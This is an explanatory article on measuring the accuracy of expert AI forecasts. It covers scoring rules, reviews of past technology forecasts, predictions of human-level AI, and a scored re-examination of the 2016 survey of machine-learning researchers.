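# How accurate expert forecasts of AI have been, subdomain by subdomain

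## How is the accuracy of an AI forecast measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, how well and by when. It belongs to the older field of technology forecasting, which the National Research Council defines broadly in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) to include predictions of a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of spread. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that by 2018 the research project AI Impacts had found around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and the earliest survey they know of on that question dates from 1972. Nobody can yet score most of these predictions. People can check narrower ones, such as whether a program would beat the best players at a game or a robot would fold laundry by a given year, once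 that year has passed.

AI is too broad for a single accuracy figure to mean much, because a forecaster may be good on one subdomain and poor on another. A subdomain is a part of AI with its own tasks and measures. Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, mathematics by problems solved, and robotics by whether a machine completes physical jobs.

Who counts as an expert also varies. Surveys of AI researchers usually sample by publication. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences of 2018 and could use the forecasts of 296 of them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that they may lack skill at forecasting. Sampling by venue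 can also mean that someone who works on image recognition is asked about household wiring. Forecasting tournaments instead emphasise past accuracy. A superforecaster is someone whom organisers have picked out for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and who may never have trained a neural network. It seems reasonable to call both groups experts, as long as comparisons treat them separately.

### Dates, probabilities and values

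A milestone forecast is about the first time an AI system does a specified thing. Forecasters can name a date or, more carefully, the year by which the probability reaches 50%. They can also give the probability that the milestone will be reached by a fixed date, such as 30% by the end of 2028. A value forecast gives a quantity at a fixed date, most often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems.

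In principle, asking for a date and asking for a probability by a date yield the same information, because enough answers of either kind trace a curve of probability against time. Grace and colleagues relied on this to combine answers to both questions. They asked half their respondents for probabilities by fixed years and the other half for the years matching fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves into one forecast. But people answer the two questions differently. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives the more accurate answer, and weighted them equally.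 This 17-year difference from wording alone is large enough to hide many of the errors one would want to measure.

Cut-off dates can also distort scores. If a forecaster gives an 80% probability to an event happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the forecast scores badly, although most people would call it close. Zhang and colleagues discuss this case and prefer a curve that gives a probability for every date over forecasts for isolated dates.

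### Scoring a set of probabilities

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster in January gives five milestones in one subdomain a 20% chance each of happening within the year, and five others an 80% chance each. By December, six of the ten have happened.

| Stated probability | Milestones | Happened | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The crudest measure is the success rate, which counts any probability above 50% as a "yes" and any below as a "no", then takes the share that were right. A forecaster who was right on seven questions out of ten has a success rate of 70%. This measure treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast, so it discards most of the information in the forecaster's probabilities.

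The Brier score keeps it. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* forecasts,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

In seven of the ten forecasts, the forecaster was 0.2 away from the outcome, for a squared error of 0.04 each. In the other three she was 0.8 away, for a squared error of 0.64 each. The total is 2.20, and the mean, 0.22, is her Brier score. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and must be halved for comparison with modern ones.

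The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by saying what they think. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that they would game the scoring system instead. If the score were the plain distance between *p* and *o*, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance would expect a score of 0.42 if she said 70% and 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. With squared distances, the expected scores are 0.21 and 0.30, so she does better by saying 70%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting her true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. Meteorologists developed much of the practice, and by the 1970s such rules also had applications in economics and psychology, according to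 *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

The log score is also strictly proper. It looks only at *q*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and a common form compares this with a uniform guess, which for a yes-or-no question is 50%:

Log score = (1/*N*) × Σ log₂(*q* / 0.5)

Higher scores are better, and zero means the forecast was no better than a uniform guess. Seven times, the forecaster gave a probability of 0.8 to the outcome that happened, scoring +0.68 each time. The other three times, the forecaster gave it 0.2, scoring −1.32 each time. The average is +0.08 bits of information, which is not much.

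The log score penalizes mistaken certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the forecaster had given 100% to the missed milestone that she put at 80%, her Brier score would have risen from 0.22 to 0.26, but her log score would have fallen to minus infinity, and no later forecasts could have raised it.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. To check it, group the forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with its outcomes:

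Calibration gap = share of the group's events that happened − stated probability

In the 80% group, four of the five milestones happened, so the gap was zero. In the 20% group, two of the five happened, a gap of 20 percentage points. If she had said 40% for that group, her Brier score would have been 0.20 instead of 0.22, so miscalibration added 0.02. With only five forecasts in a group, one event changes the share by 20 points, so this gap could easily be luck. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who said 60% for all ten milestones would have been perfectly calibrated, because six of them happened, but the forecasts would not have shown which milestones were more likely.

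Value forecasts need a slightly different tool. The continuous ranked probability score runs through every possible threshold, asks what probability the forecast gave to the result falling at or below it, and adds up the squared errors:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y*

Here *F*(*y*) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than *y*, *x* is the actual result, and the bracketed term is 1 when *y* is at least *x* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster thinks every benchmark score between 40 and 80 is equally likely, and the best system scores 70. Her CRPS is 5.8 points. When a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a prediction of 60 would have scored 10. This makes the CRPS useful for AI forecasts, because some experts give ranges and others give one figure. It assumes that the benchmark is sound, which is not always true.

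### Base rates and skill

Success rates are hard to compare across subdomains when the share of listed events that occur differs. Suppose 10% of the events occur in robotics, where the list might consist of ambitious milestones, and 50% occur in language processing, where it might consist of modest steps. A person who knows nothing about either field would be right 90% of the time in robotics by always answering "no", but could expect to be right only about 50% of the time in language processing, however they guessed. A higher success rate in robotics therefore doesn't show that the subdomain is easier to forecast or that its forecasters are better.

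The Brier score does not solve this problem. A forecaster who always states the base rate *b*, the share of events that occur, gets a Brier score of *b* × (1 − *b*). That is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the first subdomain and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. The first score looks excellent and the second looks like coin-tossing, though she has no insight into any single event in either subdomain. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather researchers, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill.

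The usual remedy is a skill score, which *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total gain available. The gain is over a baseline, a simple rule that any worthwhile forecast should beat. For Brier scores this becomes

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

With the base rate as the baseline, a forecaster who only states base rates gets a skill score of 1 − 0.09/0.09 = 0 in robotics and 1 − 0.25/0.25 = 0 in language, which removes both illusions. If a better-informed forecaster scores 0.08 in robotics and 0.20 in language, her raw score is still far better in robotics, but her skill score is 0.11 there and 0.20 in language, so her knowledge helped more in language. For the forecaster with the ten milestones, the base rate is 60%, so the baseline is 0.24 and her skill score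 is 1 − 0.22/0.24, or about 0.08.

A skill score depends heavily on the baseline. The same ten forecasts have a skill of 0.12 when measured against "always say 50%". The base rate of 60% is also known only in hindsight. Brier recognized this problem in his own example, where it rained on three occasions out of ten. Constant forecasts of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, and a guess of 20% from past climate would have scored 0.44. Meteorologists can use past climate, but a first-time event in AI has no such record, so whoever scores the forecast has to borrow a rate from some set of comparable events, and the choice of set is open to argument. Choosing a baseline is easier for benchmark scores. When scores are climbing steadily, "no change" is a weak baseline and "the trend continues" is a more demanding one.

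Even a uniform guess can be a misleading baseline. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reported the share of forecasts that beat a uniform guess. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied with the example of rolling two dice. The best possible forecast of their sum gives totals from 5 to 9 more probability than a uniform guess does, and gives the other totals less. It therefore beats the uniform guess on only two-thirds of rolls.

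Skill scores also have technical faults. Gneiting and Raftery note that they are generally not proper, even when the score they are based on is, though for the Brier skill score the gain from misreporting one's beliefs shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that skill scores are unstable on small samples, especially for rare events. This matters for AI forecasts because many records contain only a few dozen questions.

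A skill score does not remove every difference in difficulty either. Two subdomains can have the same base rate of 50%, with plenty of advance signs in one and none in the other. Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. Metaculus made a related point in response to the charge that its Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions was near chance. It said that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than 0.207 on a question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%.

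### Measuring bias

Brier scores and skill scores give the size of an error and leave out its direction. Bias is a consistent error one way, such as expecting progress later than it comes. For forecasts that name a date, a convenient measure is

Waiting-time ratio = (actual date − date of forecast) / (forecast date − date of forecast)

One way to measure a forecast's accuracy is to divide the time an event actually took by the time the forecaster expected it to take. If a forecaster said in 2020 that something would happen in 2030, and it happened in 2024, the ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. A ratio below 1 means progress came sooner than forecast, and a ratio above 1 means it came later. Dividing adjusts for lead time, the time between making a forecast and the date it can be checked. Lead times vary widely, and an error of two years is serious on a three-year forecast but trivial on a thirty-year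 one. The geometric mean is better than the ordinary mean for averaging these ratios. If one event took half the expected time and another took double, the two should cancel out, and the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, while the ordinary mean is 1.25. With either mean, an average near 1 can result from large errors in opposite directions.

Leaving out events that have not happened yet biases the result towards "sooner than expected". If someone checks in 2026 a batch of forecasts made in 2020 for 2030, only the milestones that came early will have an actual date. Their ratios of actual to predicted waiting time will all be below 1, whether or not the batch as a whole was biased. Leaving out overdue events also removes ratios above 1. For example, a forecast made in 2020 for 2024 and still unfulfilled in 2026 has a ratio of at least 1.5, with no upper limit.

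When the forecast is a full distribution, it can also be judged by the percentile at which the outcome fell. In the benchmark example, the forecaster spread her belief evenly from 40 to 80 and the result was 70, which is the 75th percentile of her forecast. One such result means little, but over many questions an unbiased and well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes spread evenly across the percentiles, with as many in the lowest tenth as in any other. If too many fall near the top, she has been underestimating the scores. Prieto used this measure but reversed it for benchmarks on which a lower number is better, so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than forecast. Date forecasts also need the opposite interpretation, because an outcome at the 10th percentile came early. He also found that opposite biases in different categories of question cancelled out when he pooled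 them, which is a good reason to measure bias by subdomain.

### Feasible, demonstrated and in common use

All of these measures depend on people agreeing about what happened and when. Deciding this by stated criteria is called resolving the forecast. For AI milestones, the hardest part is often that "AI can do X" could refer to any of several events.

Grace and colleagues asked when tasks would be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. A task can meet this definition without any lab attempting it, so there is no record of when it became feasible. A public demonstration of a system doing the task has a date, but it proves only that the task was feasible by then, and the task may have become feasible years earlier.

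Common use comes later still, and depends on prices, habits and business decisions as much as on the technology. The National Research Council gives the example of Xerox, which pioneered the graphical interface for computers but never capitalised on it, because its management did not see how the interface would combine with the personal computer. Forecasts of when the interface would be invented and when it would be common in offices would have needed quite different dates.

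A forecaster's track record can change drastically depending on which event the scorer counts. Suppose a forecaster says in 2019 that AI will do a certain office task in 2024. The task becomes feasible in 2021, a lab demonstrates it in 2023, and most offices have it by 2029. Her waiting-time ratio (the actual wait divided by the predicted wait) is 0.4 if the scorer counts feasibility, which makes her far too cautious. It is 0.8, or nearly right, if the scorer counts the demonstration, and 2.0, or far too optimistic, if the scorer counts use in most offices.

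Even careful wording may not separate forecasts of feasibility from forecasts of adoption. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" both when asking about machines that outperform people at every task and when asking about the full automation of every occupation. The two should arrive at about the same time, but the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. One explanation they offer is that some respondents considered adoption anyway when answering the question about occupations. If so, an answer about feasibility may include a guess about adoption that a scorer cannot separate out afterwards.

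## What did reviews of older technology forecasts find?

Researchers have been checking old technology forecasts against events since at least the 1970s. Few of their reviews treat AI as a separate field, but because the reviews apply the same scoring rule to many fields, they give a first indication of whether some are easier to forecast than others. In these reviews, forecasts about computing have usually been more accurate than forecasts about other fields.

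The best-known case is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight people judge the list. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation, describes them as experienced in a range of sciences, in industry and in universities. A forecast counted as a success if the panel thought it good and timely, meaning that the innovation had arrived before the century ended. Fewer than half of the forecasts succeeded. The success rate was about 80% in computers and communication, and 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, defence, materials and health.

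The 80% figure may rest on very few forecasts, since a hundred items across nine fields is an average of about 11 per field. If computing had 11 and nine came true, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The overall figure looks more reliable, because Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list, trying to be strict, and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000. Another 25% had come close, so a lenient judge could have reported a success rate of nearly three-quarters.

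Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, since they had called every item "very likely". In every failed forecast, the innovation arrived later than they predicted or not at all. The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, made a similar complaint about their expectations for materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles. He thought electronics was the only area where projecting past trends from 1966 would have underestimated progress. Albright's rule cannot detect underestimates, because it counted an innovation that arrived in 1975 the same as one that arrived in 1999.

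### Later reviews, with other rules

In 2011, analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy later renamed Bryce, checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Fye and colleagues (2013) published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest. Carie Mullins, a co-author, enlarged the sample to 1,055 verified forecasts in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). New Space Economy reports that computer and robotics forecasts were also more accurate in the larger sample, but it mixes the 2012 results with those of Fye and colleagues, so it is safer to treat these as one finding rather than two.

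*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts made ten or more years ahead and added fields such as demographics and the economy. Mullins's team looked for at least two independent sources on whether and when each event had happened, and a senior analyst checked the result. They counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, a rule Fye and colleagues also used. For example, a ten-year forecast for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

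Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a much looser rule. They counted a statement as entirely true if a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental deployment existed in any technologically developed country. Both from the US Army Research Laboratory, they collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements in their own areas of expertise, with at least four judges for each, and could give partial credit. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

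| Review | Forecasts scored | Overall success | Success by field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for the year 2000 | Under 50% | Computers and communication about 80%; eight other fields 50% or less |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Computers and autonomous or robotic technologies ahead of others |
| Mullins | 435, ten or more years ahead | About 35% | Demographics 41%, natural resources 40%, technology 37%, energy 31%, environment 29%, economy 19% |
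| Kott and Perconti | 81, for the year 2020 | 0.76, with partial credit | Sensing 0.95, cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, command and control 0.81, indirect fire 0.75, protection 0.67, vehicles and other platforms 0.66, direct fire 0.50 |

Kott and Perconti, the source of the overall rates for Fye and colleagues, also combined their own seven categories into two groups. The three "informational" categories (sensing, cyber warfare and command) averaged 0.87 over 38 statements, while the four "physical" categories averaged 0.65 over 43. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004 if half-right statements count as successes, 0.035 if they count as failures).

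Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of each forecast, and only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Field of technology did not, so the higher accuracy of forecasts about computers and robots could be luck. Mullins's 2018 study can't show whether it was, because it puts all technology into one category.

That category did only moderately well. Mullins calculated that a random guess at a date would succeed 21% of the time. Technology forecasts achieved about 20% of the possible gain over guessing, and forecasts of the economy achieved none. She concluded that every forecasting method beats an uninformed guess, but her test doesn't support this, because she assumed each method was at least as good as guessing unless there was strong evidence that it was worse. Expert panels passed the test even though only 10 of their 61 forecasts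 (16%) succeeded.

Both Mullins and Fye et al. also concluded that forecasters expect events too late about as often as too early. But Mullins could measure an error in years only when the event had happened, as it had for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. Leaving out the other 187, many of which are presumably overdue, makes the forecasters look less over-optimistic than they were.

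### Why might computing have come out ahead?

Albright's explanation is that computing had steady trends. By 1967 people could see that computers were becoming more capable and cheaper, and could use the trend to estimate when an application would become practical. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* he asked whether Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, had made computing more predictable than other fields.

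This explanation is plausible, but other fields had trends too. Discussing the Hudson Institute, Kay argued that anyone who extended the earlier pace of change in transport or new materials would have expected far more than happened. War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* also argues that mobile direct-fire weapons follow a long curve, with a fair amount of scatter, that can be used to forecast a range for future weapons. If so, physical weapons should not be so much harder to forecast than sensors. The National Research Council cautions that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change. Computing's trend lasted another thirty years and some of the others did not, but in 1967 it was much harder to know which trends would last than to see the trends themselves. None of these reviews measured the trends in each field and compared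 them with the forecasts, so the explanation remains untested.

The forecasts about computing may also have been easier. Kott and Perconti list all 81 of their statements, and one of the informational ones is "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield". Another is that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS, a radar plane that already existed, will track enemy forces. The physical statements include exoskeletons that serve as armour, vehicles that run on hydrogen fuel cells and a combat vehicle that moves through folds in the earth without touching the ground. A reader with no knowledge of military research could have guessed that the informational forecasts would do better.

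The physical group also contained forecasts that contradicted each other. Among the nine statements on direct fire, one predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship and another predicted no such guns on ground or air platforms. Two other statements disagreed about laser weapons in much the same way. At most one statement in each pair could be entirely true, so even if that one and the five remaining statements had all been right, the category would have scored about 0.78. It actually scored 0.50, the lowest of the seven categories.

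Vague wording could help or hurt a forecaster, depending on the reviewer. Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" into a definite claim that X would be available, which gives a cautious forecaster full credit if X appears. Mullins discarded forecasts that said "may" or "could", and treated "likely" as definite. Even so, 41% of her verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation. One from 1964 was that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, which seems to describe the bazooka of 1942. Another, made in 1975, was that a robotics event would happen in 1995, but the analysts dated it to 1961. In both cases the forecaster probably had something more advanced in mind, and the analysts recorded a large error.

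NASA's *Outlook for Space* needed the most interpretation of any document in Mullins's sample. It also had the highest success rate, 68%, among documents with more than ten verified forecasts. Analysts may have given vague forecasts the benefit of the doubt, although the other documents show no clear pattern. Mullins reports interpretation by document, not by field, so we can't tell whether it helped computing forecasts more than forecasts in other fields.

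The overall success rates depend heavily on how generous the judges were. If an event forecast in 1967 for 2000 came in 1980, Albright's panel would have counted a success and Mullins's team a failure, because 1980 is outside the 30% margin. If it came in 2005, the verdicts would be reversed. Kott and Perconti compare their 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-term forecasts, and consider the result encouraging for long-range forecasting. Much of the gap must come from the rules, since Kott and Perconti accepted a single working prototype anywhere, however early it appeared. Forecasters who grade themselves also report high success rates. Hines reports about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions.

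Generous scoring explains differences between fields less easily, because each review applied the same rule to all of them. Judges would have to be more generous in some fields than in others. This could happen if a prototype surveillance network looks more like the finished system than a prototype tank does, but nobody has checked by having the same judges score several fields under both a strict rule and a loose one.

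The results also depend on which forecasts were checked. The Tauri Group's 2012 study verified only about half of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess, and the 2018 study verified 57%. Mullins attributes this to a lack of time and information. A technology that was never built probably leaves fewer records than one that was, so the unverified forecasts may include more failures, though computing leaves plenty of records. Success rates in the 2018 study ranged from 19% to 41% across fields, but the rate was 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space* and less than 20% for the 61 forecasts in a 1964 study by RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military. A different selection of documents could easily have changed the ranking of fields.

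Reviewers who assess every forecast on a published list, as Albright did, cannot pick only the accurate ones. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, found that poor predictors often use a few accurate or vaguely accurate predictions to sell their next ones. But even a complete list omits developments the forecasters did not foresee. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared without any forecast, and they consider such misses as serious as false alarms.

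Computing's lead in forecast accuracy is probably real, because Albright found it, and so did Kott and Perconti in a different decade with different judges and rules. The size of the lead is much less certain, because some of it comes from what people chose to predict.

### Does computing's record apply to AI?

These reviews bear only loosely on AI, which is not one of Albright's nine fields or Kott and Perconti's seven categories. In the military list, statements that would now count as AI forecasts are spread across both groups. Automatic target recognition appears under indirect fire, a gun that finds its target and fires by itself under direct fire, a sensor that recognises targets on board under sensing, and the unmanned tank and the robotic scout vehicle under platforms. The last two belong to the "physical" group but scored well, with the judges' individual marks averaging 0.84 for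 the tank and 0.89 for the scout. Robots therefore count as a success for forecasters in two of the reviews, though on the military list a single working machine was enough for a forecast to count as fulfilled.

Many of the computing and sensing forecasts depended on existing kinds of machine becoming cheaper, smaller and better connected. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call this "grind" and contrast it with "insight", where someone has to have a new idea first. People are fairly good at estimating how long grind takes but much worse at estimating when an insight will come. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala object to arguments that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power, because these arguments depend on AI needing only grind and don't show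 that it needs no new ideas.

The early record of AI suggests that they were right to worry. Most of the failed predictions of human-level AI in their collection date from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. So people were making over-optimistic forecasts about AI in the same era that Kahn and Wiener were forecasting computers well. The computing record may be a better guide for parts of AI where progress follows a measured trend, but that has to be shown for each part.

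### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had gathered them from the literature. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% probability, or the median answer of a survey. If a prediction was about something slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged. Because each prediction counts once, a survey of many researchers has the same weight as a remark by one journalist. People who expect AI soon may also be more inclined to publish a date.

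Experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of their 33 (39%). The cynical explanation is that forecasters choose twenty years because it is near enough to make their work sound important and far enough away to avoid embarrassment. They could also reach that number honestly, since someone who believes that AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year would put the 50% point about twenty years away whether they were forecasting in 1960 or 2010. In that case, the clustering would mean that people had learned little about the date between those forecasts.

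The data did not support another popular theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictors, and only 12 of those had predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts predicted similar waiting times for AI, and concluded that there is "no such thing as an 'AI expert' for timeline predictions". Older work makes this believable. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with later events and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field. But Wise could check outcomes, while Armstrong and Sotala mostly compared predictions with each other. As they concede, two groups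 can predict the same spread of waiting times while one is more accurate. They also point out that 15 failed predictions show the same pattern as the rest, but by 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed, which excluded the longest-range ones.

Some forecasts can be scored before the event happens. If the predicted date has passed, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum for the waiting-time ratio. A probability with a deadline can be given an ordinary Brier score once the deadline passes. Disagreement between forecasts also sets a minimum for their error. Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and when two predictions are that far apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AI arrives.

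Bias is harder to measure. Until human-level AI arrives, the only dated predictions that can fail are those that expected it too soon. The 15 failures out of 95 therefore don't show that the other 80 were too optimistic. Even when it does arrive, if people can agree that it has, all 95 predictions will be checked against a single event, and someone who named the right year may just have been lucky. Albright's panel had a hundred separate innovations to check, so a forecaster who got most of them right was unlikely to have done so by luck.

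In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used case studies of five well-known predictions, including the claims made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a research field. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. These cases can illustrate overconfidence, but five famous predictions are too few and too unusual to measure how overconfident experts are in general.

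Armstrong and Sotala's more practical suggestion in the 2012 paper is to score the partial predictions that people make along the way. They draw on research that found experts perform well mostly on repeated tasks that they can break into parts and that give quick feedback. Forecasters get almost no feedback on predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, but they can check a prediction of next year's score on a mathematics test within a year.

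## How accurate was the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers?

In 2016 AI Impacts and several academic collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a hit song or winning the World Series of Poker. Armstrong and Sotala had wanted people to score partial predictions of this kind. The survey is unusually useful for comparing subdomains because one population made all the forecasts within two months and under one definition of success.

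Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Most respondents worked in universities. Respondents had fewer citations and somewhat fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) than a sample of people who did not reply. Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, drawn at random, so the forecast for each task came from between 24 people (for StarCraft) and about 50.

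As in the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that a leading lab could do the task within a year if it chose to, and AI Impacts split the respondents between two wordings. The date question asked how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the probability question asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to both, and they often disagree. For 15 of the tasks, the median answer to the date question was a 50% chance in exactly ten years. If the wording had made no difference, the median answer to the probability question would have been about 50% within ten years for all 15. It was 50% for five tasks, lower for seven and higher for three.

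The disagreement was worse for tasks where the date question produced confident answers. People who named dates gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being achieved within ten years, while people who stated probabilities gave the same tasks 57% on average. For phone banking, meaning an automated operator as good as a human one, the figures were 90% and 40%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers, as they did again in 2023.

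The answers are also heavily rounded. Thirteen of the tasks, including assembling LEGO sets, transcribing speech and writing a top-40 song, have the same 10% point (five years) and the same 50% point (ten years), so answers to the date question can't be used to tell which of them would come first in the first decade.

### Levermore's score

In a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) scored the answers to the date question as of February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He could not use the probability question because its earliest deadline was still three years away.

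He first needed an observable test for "feasible". If a task was feasible five and a half years after the survey, a lab that wanted to do it would have finished within another year. So he counted a task as feasible by then if a lab had publicly done it by February 2023, and compared the results with the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years. This test misses tasks that labs could have done but never attempted, or did without telling anyone.

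He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated by eye that the researchers had expected about 9. Linear interpolation between each task's published 10%, 50% and 90% points gives probabilities at five and a half years that sum to 9.2, which supports his estimate.

For the Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last point that had passed. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten years counted as 10%. He rounded anything lower up to 10%. That leaves only three possible forecasts:

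| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Met | Not met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, which divided by 32 gives 0.21. Over 70% of the error comes from the six tasks that labs achieved despite a forecast of 10%. They were transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, making a video of a scene from a new angle, explaining a program's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of question.

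Levermore originally published a score of 0.19. He then changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves, one in each direction, which left the count at ten but raised the score to 0.21. Single verdicts can noticeably change the score. Moving any one of the 10% tasks from "not met" to "met" adds 0.025, so if he had accepted that AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, the score would have been 0.24.

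Levermore's rounding, which he worried was unfair to the researchers, makes little difference to their score. Using the straight-line probabilities instead gives 0.22. The change is small because those probabilities improve the score on tasks that labs achieved, such as writing Python, but worsen it on tasks that labs did not achieve, such as mastering the video game Angry Birds.

Levermore concluded that the researchers did "a fairly good job", comparing their score of 0.21 with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.33 for random guesses. This seems too generous. Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share of tasks he judged to have been met, would have scored 0.215. Against that baseline the researchers' skill score is about 0.01, which is almost no improvement. Nobody knew the 31% in 2016, but a rough guess would have done nearly as well, since a constant 20% would have scored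 0.23 and a constant 40% would have scored 0.22.

### Were they too early or too late overall?

Levermore tested the forecasts for overall bias by lengthening or shortening all the predicted waits by the same factor. The score worsened to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) when the waits were 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 when they were 1.5 times shorter. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 and 0.24. He took this as some reason to distrust forecasts that differ from the researchers' by more than a factor of 1.5.

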